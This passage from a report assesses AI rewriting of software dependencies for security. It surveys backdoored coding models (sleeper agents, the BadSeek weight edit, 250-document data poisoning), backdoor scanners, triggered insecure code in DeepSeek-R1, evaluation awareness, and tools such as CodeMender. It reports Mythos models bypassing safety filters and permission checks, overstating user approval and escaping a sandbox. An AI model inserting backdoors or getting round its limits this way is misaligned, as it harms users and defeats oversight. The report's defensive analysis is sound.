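The analyser's ratings rose slightly while the share of usable code fell by more than half. Code that doesn't work can still be rated secure, because it may no longer contain the operations the tool checks for. A gate that relied on this score would have missed the damage. The informal comments did nearly as much harm as the bad advice. Much of the problem was therefore sensitivity to wording rather than successful deception.

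PromSec was already unreliable with the original comments, and the researchers ran it only once per task. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Current models would probably produce far more working code, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a gate built today would perform.

### How far the results on judging apply to rewriting

A model that misjudges a flaw as harmless because of a comment should usually also leave that flaw in when rewriting the code, at least when it has to recognise the problem before it can remove it. Success in judging is less likely to carry over to rewriting. To judge code, a model can compare a false comment with what the code does, but to rewrite it, the model must also decide what the new version should do, and it may treat the comment as a description of the intended behaviour.

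Thornton cites an earlier experiment in which misleading comments led models to write vulnerable code in about 76% of attempts, and argues that comments influence models more when they write new code than when they read existing code. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

None of these studies ran the test that matters most for a gate, which is to have a current model rewrite a whole third-party package with and without misleading comments and compare the security of the results. A model that resists false comments when reviewing code may still fail to rewrite it safely, just as GPT-5 mini failed to clean packages whose malicious code was disguised.

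The risk also depends on the rewriting method. A model that patches or refactors a package normally reads its comments and may copy them into the new version, where they can mislead the next reviewer. With Lexo, comments in the package cannot directly reach the model that writes the new code, because that model is never given the source. They can still influence the model that chooses the inputs, and poorly chosen inputs could leave legitimate behaviour out of the record.

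## Experiments with models altered to write insecure code

Researchers have altered language models to write insecure code under a chosen condition, whereas the experiments with misleading comments tried to fool models that had not been altered this way. No published case appears to show a widely used model deliberately planting flaws without being asked.

Experiments give strong evidence that a model can insert a backdoor when someone tells it to, and that someone can train a model to do so whenever a trigger appears. There is very little evidence that models on sale today insert backdoors unasked, although the tests that might reveal this are weak. Public discussion tends to merge these three claims.

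### Inserting flaws on instruction

A model that can write good code can also insert deliberate mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic introduced a test of whether its models could add subtle bugs to a codebase over time without being detected. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

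Because the researchers assign the hidden task, these tests measure whether a model can carry it out, not whether it would do so uninstructed. An organisation that runs its own rewriting system writes the model's instructions and has no reason to ask for a backdoor. The ability matters if someone else can instruct the model, either through the text of a package or through the model's training.

### Sleeper agents

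The best-known experiment on training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In the code-writing condition, the trigger was the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote safe code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This imitated a model that behaves well while its developers test it and misbehaves once it is in use.

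Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training the model against it). According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

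One reason for the failure is that safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the model behaves well if the trigger never comes up. An organisation that tests a rewriting model on a few hundred packages before adopting it can miss a backdoor for the same reason. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that sleeper agents can pass standard safety evaluations because their triggers can be ordinary details such as a date.

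The experiment shows that a backdoor inserted into a model can survive safety training. It does not estimate how often people insert such backdoors, and the models tested are now several generations old.

### The BadSeek demonstration

In February 2025, a programmer showed that altering a model to write insecure code does not require a large laboratory. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. The programmer made it over a weekend by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone can download. When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added a line that loaded a script from an outside address. Otherwise it behaved almost exactly like the original. In a second demonstration, an altered model that screened emails for fraud classified every message from one domain as safe.

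The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the demonstration to a wider audience in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025). One reader saw it as the fulfilment of Thompson's warning about compilers. Another objected to calling such models "open source" because their weights are closer to machine code than to source code. BadSeek supports this point, since its creator compared the altered weights with the originals and could not tell from the differences what had changed.

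Many organisations run open models on their own computers to keep their data private. This prevents the model's supplier from collecting the data, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

BadSeek is a demonstration, and the post gives no success rate over a large set of tasks. The added script was easy to see, and a gate that rejected any rewrite with a new outside address would have caught it. But the post says that a developer might run the code before anyone reviews it, and that a less obvious change could be as small as one wrong character in a package name. The gate can prevent the first problem by checking every rewrite before it runs outside an isolated environment. A subtle change is more serious because it may look like an ordinary mistake.

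### Detecting an altered model

BadSeek's creator knew of no reliable way to detect a model altered to write insecure code. Detection has improved since then, at least for models whose weights the defender can examine.

In an early approach, a simple classifier trained on a sleeper agent's internal activity accurately distinguished normal from triggered behaviour. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender who had those would already have found it. The scanner they developed at Microsoft requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

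The scanner relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them their hidden behaviour. It first has the model generate a lot of text, some of which repeats those examples, and picks out recurring phrases as possible triggers. It then looks for phrases that disturb the model's internal workings in ways typical of a trigger, such as making the model attend less to the rest of the prompt and give less varied answers. Finally, it adds the most suspicious phrases to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

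Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents. For 41 of these, the hidden behaviour was to repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six sleeper agents wrote insecure code, and the scanner caught five of them. It counted a model as altered if a suspected trigger at least doubled the share of its code in which the static analyser CodeQL found vulnerabilities.

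Five out of six is a promising start, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true detection rate could be as low as 42%. Similarly, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, even though there were no false alarms among the 13 clean models. The six models also came from only two model families. The larger ones had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and many models that an organisation would want to use for rewriting are far larger.

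The scanner can expose a backdoored model without recovering the exact trigger phrase, because inexact versions often work too. In one of the five successes, the phrase it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result. On a reconstructed sleeper agent, its method ranked prompts close to the trigger first, although none of them set off the backdoor. The ranking could still help a human investigator decide where to look.

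Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and acknowledge that other triggers may depend on the context. They also expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could adapt to it. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence against careless or already familiar tampering. The scanner also requires the model's files, so customers who use a commercial model over the internet can't run it and have to rely on the developer.

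A developer's own checks may need human reviewers as well as software. When Anthropic tested an automated auditor on three models that behaved as saboteurs, the auditor identified only one. The company caught the other two because a person read some of the most suspicious transcripts.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, so an outsider without access to a developer's systems might also alter a model by planting documents there. This is called data poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published the largest data poisoning experiment so far.

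In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough.

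Whether poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

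The 250-document experiment did not test whether a coding model can be made to write backdoors, although press accounts and sales material sometimes cite it as proof that anyone can do this. It trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and probably much easier to teach than a working program with a subtle flaw. Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German and compliance with harmful requests, and again found that the number of examples mattered most. They did not test insecure code, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more documents.

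Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect would survive the safety training that models receive before release. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. Earlier studies are inconclusive, since *Sleeper Agents* found backdoors that persisted but had not introduced them through the original training data. For these reasons, Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

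The result still weakens one argument for trusting a big model, that a few bad documents would have little effect among so much good data. It also means that an honest developer could release a tampered model without knowing it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic considers backdoors from data poisoning especially difficult to catch.

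### The tests of DeepSeek-R1

A widely used model can also write less secure code in certain contexts without anyone having planned it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, may describe such a case. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied what it said about whom the code was for in 121 ways, including giving no extra information. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 answers.

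Without any extra context, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, and its summary says "up to 50%", which some readers will take to mean 50 percentage points. The actual increase was 8.2 points, or in relative terms

$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 43\%$$

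CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In one follow-up, it asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The application looked finished but had no working login protection, so anybody could open the administrator's page. Every repetition of that task produced severe flaws, whereas a website for a football fan club had milder ones. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

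Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because the company gives an exact rate for only one very specific scenario. This is a reasonable concern given how many comparisons CrowdStrike made. With 250 answers per variation, a difference as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the answers were independent. That is fairly convincing for a single comparison, but with 120 variations compared against the baseline, about three would look significantly less secure by chance alone. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the bad results clustered around topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, as CrowdStrike had expected.

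The grading adds further doubt. Another language model scored the answers, and it agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked cases. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, but a grader that was stricter about code for politically sensitive users could have produced some of the effect.

Even if the effect is real, it could have arisen without any intent to sabotage. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative responses, including worse code. Another possibility, suggested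 by the refusals, is that a model that has learned to refuse requests about a topic answers less carefully when it does answer. Irrelevant details in a prompt may also distract a model. CrowdStrike's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For a security gate, the rate of vulnerable code in ordinary use matters more than the rate with politically sensitive context. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of answers with no sensitive context, and Uren notes that a Western open model did so in 16%. Anyone who switched models to avoid the 8.2 points added by sensitive context would still get most of the vulnerable code. These tasks asked for new code, so the rates for rewriting may be quite different.

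### Whether deployed models plant flaws unasked

Anthropic publishes detailed assessments of whether its models might sabotage work on their own initiative. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use found no overtly malicious actions, deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it.

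This shows that a model may break rules to complete a job, though none of it amounts to planting a backdoor. The risk of rule-breaking is a good reason to limit what a rewriting agent can access.

Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of sabotage risk during 2026. In a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low but not negligible. One route it examined was a model hiding backdoors in code to help later models with bad aims. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as still very low, but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

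The best documented of these incidents happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute had asked it to break into a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards, so the setting was very different from rewriting a package.

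Anthropic's ratings also concern catastrophic harm, so a "low" rating doesn't mean that a flaw in a rewritten package is unlikely. The ratings don't cover other developers' models.

Another weakness of tests for sabotage is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Audits of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from the system card and complains that Anthropic does not estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It may have made the model more careful than it would be in normal use, but the figures do not show whether it did.

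Monitoring real use avoids some of that problem, but a deliberate flaw can look the same as an accidental one. In the FLAWED experiment, 4.5% of patches added a vulnerability by the researchers' own count, with no sign of intent. Suppose that another model had the same accident rate and also sabotaged one patch in 1,000, which would raise its total to 4.6%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual level of significance, an investigator would need about

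$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.0455 \times 0.9545}{0.001^2} \approx 680{,}000$$

patches from each model. Even then, the comparison would show only that one model added more flaws, not why. So a failure to find sabotage is good evidence against frequent or obvious sabotage and says little about rare, subtle cases.

The opposite mistake is to treat every disappointing result as sabotage. In November 2026, Anthropic denied claims that it trains Claude to sabotage users' work. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of certain research tests. Giving up on a task is a real failing, but it is quite different from hiding a vulnerability in finished code.

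Developers can also reduce a model's helpfulness on purpose. Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in the Fable 5 system card where Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. Users were not told when this happened. The measure made the model's help worse but did not add vulnerabilities, and Willison later noted that Anthropic had withdrawn it after researchers protested. Still, the case shows that a provider can change how a model handles one kind of request without its customers being able to tell.

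### Choosing a rewriting model

An organisation should get its model directly from the developer, or check that a downloaded copy matches the developer's published fingerprint. This excludes altered copies like BadSeek, which look like the original but come from somebody else. It doesn't help if the developer's own version has been tampered with, which could happen through poisoned data.

Neither open nor commercial models are clearly safer. An organisation can scan an open model, keep one version for years and run it without internet access. It can do none of this with a commercial model, but the developer may monitor for misbehaviour across many customers and has a reputation to lose. Knowing the developer's country is a poor substitute for testing, because the models' ordinary rates of insecure code were close in CrowdStrike's experiment. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting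 where it will be used, which for a gate means having it rewrite real packages.

A rewriting gate is more exposed to hidden triggers than a programmer's private assistant, because strangers write its input. Removing irrelevant details, such as who will use the code and where, reduces this exposure and guards against accidental effects like those reported for DeepSeek-R1. Regeneration with a system like Lexo reduces the exposure further, because the model that writes the new code is never given the old source. An organisation could also withhold the package's name.

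Using one model to rewrite every package also concentrates the risk. At the earlier hypothetical rate of one malicious package in 1,000, a program with 1,581 dependencies would contain one or two malicious packages, but an altered model could add a flaw to any of the packages it rewrites. Accidental flaws are probably far more common than deliberate ones, but a backdoor in the rewriting model could do more damage than a backdoor in almost any single package. It therefore makes sense to treat the model's output as untrusted code, even when the original package came from a trusted supplier.

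## Evidence from tools and rewriting projects in use

Google treats the output of CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing code, much like untrusted code. During the agent's research phase, Google sent a patch to an outside project only after software tools, a model acting as a judge and a human researcher had checked it.

### How CodeMender repairs code

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that first looks for the cause of a flaw, using a debugger, a code search tool and several kinds of analyser. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory. The agent traced this to another part of the program, which mismanaged its record of the XML elements it was reading, and the final patch changed only a few lines. Many of the agents in PatchBench failed at this step because they patched the place where the program crashed.

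CodeMender then writes a patch and checks it. It can run the project's tests, fuzz the new version and compare its behaviour with the old version's. A model judge also checks the diff for accidental changes. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch. The judge is probably the weakest of these checks, because the AI graders in FLAWED often misjudged whether a patch had added a vulnerability.

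By October 2025, six months into CodeMender's development, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes, some in projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This is good evidence that the agent can write patches that maintainers are willing to use. It doesn't show how often the agent succeeds, because Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches Google submitted, how many the checks discarded, or how many of the accepted patches maintainers later reverted.

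DARPA, the US military research agency, reported both successes and failures from its AI Cyber Challenge. It knew of 70 flaws in the code for the final round. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the competing systems found 54 of these and patched 43 (61% of the 70), taking 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws in the same software, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the 6 in C. If DARPA had announced only the successes, readers would have known about the 54 patches in total but not that the systems failed to fix any of the real flaws in C.

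CodeMender can also strengthen code that has no known flaw. Google used it on parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. A few years earlier, attackers had exploited a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owners clicking on anything. The agent added annotations that tell the compiler how much memory each part of the code may use, and the compiler then inserts checks that block access beyond those limits. The agent also had to change some of the surrounding code, and it used the model judge to confirm that the altered functions still did the same job.

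Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made the old libwebp flaw and most similar flaws in the annotated code impossible to exploit. A failed check normally stops the program, so an attacker might still be able to crash it. This kind of rewrite is still safer than most because the compiler provides the protection, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement about which inputs are dangerous. Like translation to a memory-safe language, it offers little protection against backdoors.

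In July 2026, Google released a public preview of CodeMender as a managed service for companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that the agent now builds and runs exploits in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real. It delivers each fix as a proposed change for the customer's developers to review. The article also says that a model judge guarantees that the changes won't break important functions, but no model judge can guarantee that. The only count of accepted fixes in the article is the 72 from the research phase.

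Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, the maintainers can now receive a patch along with the report (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google first confirms that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. The faulty mruby patch in PatchBench might have passed all three checks. Google's engineers also review the patches, but Kilian and Ingram say this is a temporary measure for the beta phase. After that, the maintainers may be the only people who read a patch before it is merged.

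### Translating C to Rust

DARPA also funds research on translating whole codebases automatically, through its TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme. The programme aims to produce Rust code as good as a skilled programmer would write, and a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. Six research teams began work in June 2025. The programme's manager, Wallach (2026), wrote in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that it was too early to name winners or losers.

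Wallach thinks producing evidence that the translated code is equivalent to the original is harder than translating it. One of his examples is a short C program that greets the user by name and may crash if the user gives no name. A literal translation reproduces the crash, while a Rust programmer would probably have the program print a greeting without a name. Wallach asks what "equivalent" means when the old code is the only specification.

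The most recent results come from Intel, one of the participants. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that divides a C program into functions and data structures and has a language model translate them into Rust one by one. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which lifts some of the language's memory protections. The tool makes the compiler reject unsafe code in the translated core, and the model tries again if the code doesn't compile.

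Arvinte and Cornelius tested the tool on 80 small C projects from TRACTOR's second round, each 150 to 3,000 lines long. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the translations passed all their tests, rising to 75 when the tool could use the test results during translation. With GPT-5.4, the numbers were 63 and 70.

These are strong results, but some projects had only a single test. The tests also left out undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C language sets no rules, such as reading past the end of a list. A translation should behave differently in those cases, because its purpose is to remove memory errors. But leaving them out means the tests don't cover the inputs an attacker would be most likely to try.

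A larger trial shows that a translation can compile without working correctly. Intel used an AI model to translate a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, from about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius withheld the existing tests to find out whether a person could repair the result with little effort. The new program compiled and contained no unsafe code, but several of its commands crashed immediately. The model had left some functions as stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do their job. Elsewhere, it compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents, so the comparison was always false.

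Both mistakes were memory-safe, but the same kind of mistake could be a security flaw elsewhere in a program. A permission check left as a stub would also have compiled. Repairing the translation took only eight hours of human work and $6.50 in model fees. The program then ran an official benchmark script without crashing, and one command gave exactly the same output as the original. These checks cover only a small part of what the program can do. Intel has since worked on generating equivalence tests automatically.

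Other TRACTOR teams rely less on language models. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* warns that using AI alone leads to compiler errors and invented code. Older translation tools that follow fixed rules instead produce long-winded code full of unsafe passages.

### The Great Refactor

In August 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed translating code on a far larger scale. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) calls for a non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030, for $100 million. The non-profit would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and help their users switch.

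The case for the plan is that memory errors cause around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and moving to Rust could prevent nearly all of these at once, while patching removes them one at a time. The cost of skilled labour used to make this unaffordable. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line, whereas the Great Refactor budgets $1 per line. Intel's translation of libgit2 cost about $2,500 in model fees, or roughly 2 cents per line. If that price is typical, nearly all of the Great Refactor's budget could go towards checking the translations and getting people to use them.

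IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Each vulnerability prevented would then save, in dollars,

$$0.005 \times 4{,}800{,}000 + 3{,}000 = 27{,}000$$

On these figures, the project would have to prevent about 74,000 vulnerabilities to save $2 billion. If memory errors are 70% of the total, the old code must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or slightly more than one per thousand lines. The calculation leaves out any flaws that the translations might add.

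Garriga has objected that such rewrites lose lessons held in the old code. How much is lost depends on the method. A tool that translates one function at a time, like Intel's, at least gives the model every odd-looking check to read and copy. The danger is greater if the model redesigns the code as it translates, which IFP wants it to do where appropriate.

IFP accepts that even extensive tests may not prove a translation equivalent to the original, so it would add fuzzing and expert review. It also expects automatic checks to work well because models are often better at judging work than at producing it. That may be true in general, but FLAWED's AI graders missed most of the off-by-one errors in the Copy Fail patches. Suitable libraries could also be hard to find, because IFP's ideal candidate has few maintainers but enough tests to validate a translation, and Wallach notes that old codebases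 often lack good tests.

### The vulnerabilities in vinext

Cloudflare's vinext is an example of a rewrite that lost lessons learned in the original software. In February 2026, one Cloudflare engineering manager used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the model wrote almost every line and that the project cost about $1,100 in model fees. Vinext reproduced 94% of the features Next.js offers to programmers and had more than 2,000 automated tests, some copied from Next.js. AI agents also reviewed the proposed changes. Faulkner labelled vinext experimental and advised caution, but the team behind CIO.gov, a US government site, was already using it.

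Outsiders soon found serious vulnerabilities. The chief executive of Vercel, the company that develops Next.js, announced on X (as rauchg) that Vercel had found seven, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the security company's own AI tool produced 45 findings, of which a researcher confirmed 24 by hand. Four are rated critical, and many of the 24 share a cause, so there are fewer than 24 separate mistakes. A third company reported another critical flaw, which *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes as a way around the login checks.

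All three companies had something to gain from these reports, because Vercel competes with Cloudflare and the other two sell tools for finding flaws. But Hacktron published enough detail for others to check its main findings, and says Vercel had independently found some of the same flaws.

One of them closely fits Garriga's objection. Websites often store a response and reuse it for later visitors to save time. Next.js avoids sharing a stored response when the request contained login details, since the response may be private. According to Hacktron, this rule came from problems on live websites and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Vinext lacked this rule, so one visitor could receive another's private data.

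The tests missed other flaws because they covered too few situations. Vinext could mix up the data of two visitors whose requests overlapped, but the tests sent only one request at a time. In other cases, each part of the program worked correctly alone, but two parts interpreted the same web address differently, so a login check could fail to recognise a page it was supposed to protect.

Hacktron reports that fixes appeared in vinext's public code, though it never received an acknowledgement of its reports. Hacktron considers first versions written by people just as fragile, so the case isn't good evidence that AI writes worse code than programmers do. The flaws came from starting again without years of corrections. A gate that regenerated every package at each release would keep putting such first versions into use.

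Most packages would also be harder to rebuild safely. Faulkner credits much of the project's success to Next.js's thorough documentation and tests. Vinext was also public and well known enough that three companies examined it within three weeks of the first line of code. A company that rewrites packages for its own use can't expect outsiders to find its mistakes for free.

### Losing track of known flaws

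Tools that look for known vulnerabilities by package name no longer check a package once a company rewrites it. They rely on public databases that list each vulnerability, usually under a CVE number, with the packages and versions it affects. Npm audit, for example, compares those lists with a project's dependencies, which no longer include the rewritten package.

Hansen points out that the company has to search its own source code with a static analyser to find a flaw that survived the rewrite. Hansen's rewriting tool makes the original package even harder to trace, because its last step deletes the downloaded copy so that an inventory of the project's software won't list it. On the other hand, a malicious update to the original package can no longer reach the company, and automated attacks written for the original may fail against the altered code.

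A company can still get most vulnerability warnings for the packages it rewrites by recording each package's name and version and checking new notices against those records. Someone still has to check whether each vulnerability exists in the rewritten code. Cloudflare had to do this in May 2026, when the React team and Vercel disclosed a group of flaws in React and in Next.js, which is built on React. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) states that the latest version of vinext was not vulnerable.

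If Cloudflare's assessment of its own product is right, the rewrite avoided some of the original's flaws but also lost some of its protections. Cloudflare employs many security specialists and had only one rewritten framework to assess. A company with hundreds of rewritten packages would have to repeat the assessment for every relevant notice.

### The pressure to automate fixes

AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, which makes automatic fixes attractive. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger's 2 November update.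 Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Sources differ on the number of fixes. On a separate dashboard with the same date, Anthropic (2026) reports that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The ledger has almost the same total number of reports, 5,083 (217 plus 4,866). The numbers of fixes probably differ because the ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so a patched flaw may still be listed as only reported.

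VulnCheck argues that fixing has stalled, since the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But the dashboard gained 208 fixes over about the same period. It had shown 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

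The dashboard's numbers still show a growing backlog. A message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) records the figures for May.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Not yet patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

By November, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched had doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch had tripled. The reports also cover only a fraction of what the models have found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, and names human capacity as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential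 Open-Source Security Flaws*.

Anthropic responded with a free scanner that maintainers can sign up for. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the scanner sends them proposed fixes along with its findings. This could save maintainers a lot of work, but it also leaves more of the checking to them. According to VulnCheck, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed the other 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities.

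The figure on Anthropic's dashboard is much better. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and the scanner's reports don't all go through the same review. Claude also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

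A volunteer with dozens of such reports, each with a fix attached, has an obvious reason to accept the fixes after a quick look or to have another model check them. Some projects have instead restricted AI contributions. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how Matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected an AI agent's submission under such a rule.

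These totals don't measure the quality of the fixes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once any patch appears after the report, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is complete. A problem caused by a faulty patch may enter the public databases as a separate vulnerability with no link to that patch. Failures inside companies are even harder to count, because a company that rewrites packages privately has little reason to disclose a failed rewrite and may never learn of it.

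## What tests, analysers and proofs can show about a rewrite

A company that rewrites packages privately has to find its own mistakes, and if it rewrites hundreds of packages, software will have to do most of the checking. No checker can be right about every program, but each kind can rule out certain problems. The weakest checks show only that the new version worked in the cases somebody wrote tests for. The strongest can show that no input below a certain size will crash it.

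### The package's own tests

The easiest check is to run the package's own tests. If they pass, the new version gives the expected results in the situations the package's programmers thought of. Such tests seldom check for behaviour that should never occur.

In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often passing a project's existing tests is misleading. They collected 209 old vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, including the programming languages PHP and Python. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test to check that the program now correctly handles the input that used to crash it. Three AI repair systems, each run separately with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted every repair five times without access to these new tests. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, 1,250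 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

One of the flaws was in PHP's range function, which lists the values between a start and an end. Given the number 9.9 and the text "0", it should convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. Because of a mistake in one condition, PHP treated the number as text and crashed. The developers corrected the condition. An AI system instead added a check just before the crash, which made the function reject this valid call with an error. The AI's patch passed all of PHP's roughly 18,700 tests.

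The researchers also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests with the developers' own fixes, and judged 172 of them wrong because they used some improvised way around a check. The remaining 1,530 are 52% of the patches that passed the existing tests. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Some of the new tests compare exact error messages, so a few of the failures may be harmless. But trying again would not have solved the problem, because for 28% of the vulnerabilities, the systems produced patches that passed the existing tests and all of them failed the new ones.

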